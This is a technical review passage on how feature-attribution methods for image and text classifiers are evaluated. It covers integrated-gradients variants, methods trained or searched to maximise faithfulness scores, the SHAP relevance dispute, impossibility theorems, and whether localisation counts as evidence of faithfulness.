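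Several recent methods replace the straight path of integrated gradients with a curved one produced by an image generator, so that the images along the way look more natural. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested whether this helps by comparing 15 methods on ImageNet photographs and on collections of pet and flower pictures, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

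Five of the nine metrics concern faithfulness, and three measure whether the scores fall on the object. The last compares the maps for two different classes, since a map that hardly changes between classes can't explain why the model chose one of them. Every test that removed pixels replaced them with the dataset's mean colour.

A generated path changes three things at once. The reference is noise instead of black, each image gets its own noise pattern (found by running the generator backwards), and the path bends. Kavak and Wachinger tested each change separately for two generators, with 48 comparisons per change and generator. Each cell shows the number of comparisons in which the change improved the attributions, made no clear difference, or worsened them.

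| Change | Diffusion model | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path between the same endpoints | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Then swap the noise patterns between images | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Replace the whole generated path with a straight one from random noise | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

Curving the path made results worse with the diffusion model and made little overall difference with PixelDiT. Mathematically, it can be expected to help little because, by completeness, the endpoints fix the total score, and the path's shape only changes how that score is divided among features. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the path's shape doesn't change the division either.

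The best method averages over straight paths from 16 random noise images. The table shows five of the nine metrics, averaged over datasets and networks. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. "On object" is the share of images whose top-scoring pixel lies on the object.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Faithfulness correlation (higher) | On object (higher) | Similarity between classes (lower) |
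|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Expected gradients (references from the dataset) | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| Generated path, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Generated path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| One noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
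| 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Among the methods tested on both networks, the one that averages over 16 noise references ranked first on seven metrics and second on the other two. It takes 1,600 gradient steps per image, compared with a nominal 100 for most of the other methods. With a single noise reference and 100 steps, it does worse on insertion than the expected gradients method.

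The choice of filler may also favour the noise references. In a linear model with weights w, replacing a feature x with the value m lowers the output by w·(x − m), and integrated gradients with reference r returns w·(x − r). The ranking is therefore best when the reference equals the filler. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably much closer than black to the mean colour of a photograph. Rankings of methods often change with the replacement rule, so repeating the test with black filler would be informative.

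Even the winner's faithfulness correlation is only 0.207. Its scores are a poor guide to what happens when random sets of pixels disappear.

### Training a method on the score

Instead of designing an attribution method and then testing it, one can train it on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this for insertion and deletion. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier fixed and trains a second network:

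1. The second network reads the classifier's internal representations and gives each pixel a score.
2. Training draws a number k at random, keeps roughly the top k pixels, and replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise.
3. The reward is the probability that the classifier gives to its original class.

Because k is random, the average reward estimates the area under the insertion curve. The objective covers only retention. Møller and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as equivalent under a single replacement rule, but their deletion formula removes the *least* important pixels first, whereas the usual deletion test starts with the most important ones. A good insertion score doesn't guarantee a good score on the usual deletion test.

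The ranking with the largest area also does not always contain the best set of every size. In an earlier example, feature a was the best single feature but b and c were the best pair, and no ranking can put a first and also have b and c as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that this ranking gives the best set of every size if those sets are nested, but they acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models.

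They tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for five of the methods, so a higher value is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| NEMt (learned masks) | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
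| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM came first on three models but fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because it predicts the scores in a single pass, whereas most of the other methods run calculations on each image's output. NEMt is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed to find a set of features rather than rank them.

Ra-NEM also did well on some metrics it was not trained on. Zeroing its top 16.8 percent of pixels was enough, on average, to change ResNet50's predicted class, compared with 24.2 percent for RISE and 31.3 percent for integrated gradients. Averaged over the models, slight input noise changed Ra-NEM's attributions less than any other method's, though at least two methods were steadier on both ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. Scrambling the classifier's weights changed Ra-NEM's attributions almost completely. This passes a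 common sanity check, but the check is easy here because the second network takes its input from those same weights.

On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients under each of three replacement rules. It scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, compared with 0.198 for RISE with blur. Ra-NEM was trained on the same three rules, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform under others. A side experiment gives stronger evidence, because a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros and blur, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three.

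Gains that seem to come from training on a score can have another source. DiffIG, a generated-path method, steers its paths with a predictor of its own insertion and deletion score. According to Kavak and Wachinger, DiffIG's published results show that it still reaches 96 to 99 percent of the best score with the steering switched off, which suggests that most of the score comes from averaging over many paths.

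### Finding the best ranking by search

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) call a metric solvable if a procedure can find the explanation that scores best on it. For short texts, they do this without training, using beam search to find a ranking of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later used the same kind of search to find the limits of these scores. Some metrics need no search; for example, occlusion is optimal by definition if the metric is the rank correlation between attribution scores and the effects of removing single words.

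The search was tested on a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Even the narrowest search, which keeps one partial ranking at each step, beat LIME on both scores and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

To check whether the search merely exploits the metric, they also planted evidence. They assigned labels at random, then revealed each label in the text by either inserting a sentence or swapping common words, such as using "a" in one class and "the" in the other. A model trained on these texts can succeed only by using the planted words. The table gives the two target scores on the original model, followed by the share of top-ranked words that were planted. "One class" means they altered only texts of one class.

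| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sentence, both classes | Sentence, one class | Swaps, both classes | Swaps, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
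| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search clearly beats the other methods on the scores it optimises, but it finds the most planted words in only one of the four settings. In that setting, deleting the planted sentence turns the text into a typical member of the other class, so comprehensiveness happens to be a good measure of whether a method finds the planted words. The gradient has the worst scores of any real method, yet it finds more of the planted sentence than the search does when both classes are altered.

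Zhou and Shah read their results as support for optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency directly. They ask why anyone who accepts these metrics as the measure of quality would use a method that scores worse on them. This argument is hard to reject if the metrics define faithfulness. For example, if an engineer wants to know which five words to delete to lower the output most, search finds them better than LIME or SHAP.

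If the score is only a sign of faithfulness, optimising it weakens the evidence. A high comprehensiveness score is evidence of LIME's faithfulness partly because nobody fitted LIME to that score, whereas the same score from a search mainly shows that the search worked. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. The results on planted words support this second reading, since the search gained far more on the target scores than on finding evidence the model was known to use. But the search didn't do badly at finding that evidence, and it stayed ahead on the target scores when Zhou and Shah added substantial noise to its ranking, so it isn't just exploiting a few unusual inputs.

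They add that any method can be turned into a metric, for example by measuring how far other explanations are from its own. The method then gets the best score by definition. They propose instead to measure whether an explanation helps people do something useful, such as find a spurious pattern in the data.

### The dispute over SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang argued in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more weight than relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small decision tree. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the input is (1,1,2). The tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 for one combination of the other features, 7 for another, and 0 for the rest, including both combinations with x₃ = 2.

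Keeping feature 1 therefore guarantees the output, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1}. In the logical sense, feature 1 is relevant and features 2 and 3 are not. The SHAP calculation starts from the average output for each set of kept features, with all values of the other features equally likely:

| Features kept | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
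| Average output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The next table shows the effect of adding feature 1 to each set. A set's weight is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in that set come before feature 1.

| Already kept | Change when feature 1 joins | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 − 17/12 = −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| {2} | 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
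| {3} | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/36 |
| {2,3} | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/36 |
| Sum | | | 0 |

Feature 2 changes the average only when it joins first, which gives 1/3 · (5/3 − 17/12) = 1/12, or about 0.08. Feature 3 changes the average when it joins first or directly after feature 2, which gives 1/3 · (−11/12) + 1/6 · (−7/6) = −0.5. So the feature that determines the output scores 0, while the two irrelevant features get nonzero scores.

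Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a value that is 1 if the kept features are a guaranteed sufficient set and 0 otherwise. In the example, a set has the value 1 exactly when it contains feature 1, so the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0. In general, a feature has a corrected score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

One possible reply is that SHAP measures something else. Its scores add up to −5/12, the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average output, 17/12. Feature 1 scores 0 because learning its value lowers the expected output when little else is known and raises it when x₃ = 2 is known, and these effects cancel. Learning feature 3's value lowers the expected output for someone who doesn't know feature 1. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attribution methods is correct,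 because the answer depends on which properties the user wants.

The reply justifies the calculation, but not the way many users read a score of zero, as "this feature made no difference", which is false here. Removal and retention tests agree with the logical analysis. Using the same averages, keeping only feature 1 preserves the output exactly, and removing only feature 1 lowers it from 1 to 1/2. Feature 3 has the largest absolute SHAP score, but removing it changes nothing and keeping it alone gives 1/2.

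The corrected scores also have weaknesses. They ignore how much the output changes, and for numerical outputs they depend on the threshold ε, so a feature's relevance can appear and disappear as ε changes, as in the 4-2-1 model. They also take a lot of computation. For complex models, nuSHAP, the program that estimates the scores, checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which brings back the problem with applicant numbers and other rare values.

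Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical rankings. The average ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0 on handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation overstates the disagreement on the simplest datasets. The comparison shows that the two programs measure different things, but it doesn't show which is more useful.

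### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near an input. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of approval. The main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs.
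- Linearity: if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is generally true of neural networks.

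Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the feature's score can reliably distinguish between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". If sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly detects each behaviour, in the worst case over all models, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves.

Two models with a single feature can receive the same attribution score but respond differently to a small change in the input. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 4x up to x = ½ and 3 − 2x after that. Both output 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a slight increase from x = 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The proof builds such pairs for any two local behaviours and any score.

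The score of 1 correctly describes what happens in both models if the feature is set to 0. The theorem therefore shows only that attributions aren't guaranteed to answer this other question, not that they are meaningless. SHAP and integrated gradients both have the properties in question, so, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the theorem doesn't show that reasonable properties contradict one another. The problem is that these properties don't help with the user's task.

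The theorem also does not rule out methods that work on typical models, although the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are not encouraging. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could identify if raising a feature raises the output locally, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. They determined the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, though the features were single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

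The theorem does not apply to testing the model directly, because the user is no longer restricted to the attribution. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. A formula by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of about 92 percent, and give no false positives if the output is constant. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, over 90 percent sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. This is feasible for an audit, but only after someone has defined the task, including which features may change and by how much.

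### Agreement between metrics

If all the metrics measured faithfulness well, they would rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. Møller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues as showing that removal scores depend on the replacement rule, the number of steps and whether the highest- or lowest-scoring features are removed first. Newer results show that the rankings differ even when the replacement rule stays the same.

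Kavak and Wachinger tested 13 configurations on both networks. Based on their published averages, deletion and insertion rank these configurations similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.78. Monotonicity correlation measures whether groups of pixels with higher scores have larger effects. It and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but their rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.08. Gradient-Input, for example, ranks first on monotonicity correlation and eighth on deletion.

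Zhou and Shah examined a metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as words are restored from least to most important. Random orders scored higher on it than every real attribution method.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) split faithfulness into separate checks for SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets, kept those whose error was within 15 percent of the best, and shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount. The table gives the percentage of cases that failed each check.

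| Check | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has a larger effect than the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

LIME and SHAP can usually distinguish the most important feature from the least important, but the sizes of their scores are unreliable. Between 26 and 33 percent of the features they marked as nearly irrelevant still noticeably affected the output or the explanation. LIME may have done better partly because a small fixed shift is closer to what it measures than to what SHAP measures, since SHAP compares the input with an average over other inputs.

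### Better localised explanations

Localisation, which is easily mistaken for faithfulness, is whether the highest scores fall on the part of the image that a person would point to. In Kavak and Wachinger's tests on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM placed its top pixel on the object in 91 percent of images, more often than any other method. But its faithfulness correlation was about zero, and its maps for two different classes were very similar (0.86, where 1 means identical), so it finds objects whether or not the model uses them for the class in question.

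In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examine a training method meant to improve explanations by rewarding a classifier if its heatmap moves along with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer according to their gradients. The team trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the reward to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but training did not use the outlines.

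| Measure | Ordinary training | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps became better localised for all three tumour types, but the removal and retention scores showed no consistent gain, with one better, one worse and one unchanged. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. For meningioma, the pattern was reversed, with insertion getting worse and deletion improving.

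The study used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed. It also compared two networks, and the range of possible scores varies by model, so even a gain on all three scores would have been hard to interpret. The results still show that better localisation is no evidence of better faithfulness. A faithful heatmap for these scans might even lie partly outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the image, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were correct about 94 percent of the time, although the hottest pixel was inside the tumour in fewer than 13 percent of scans.
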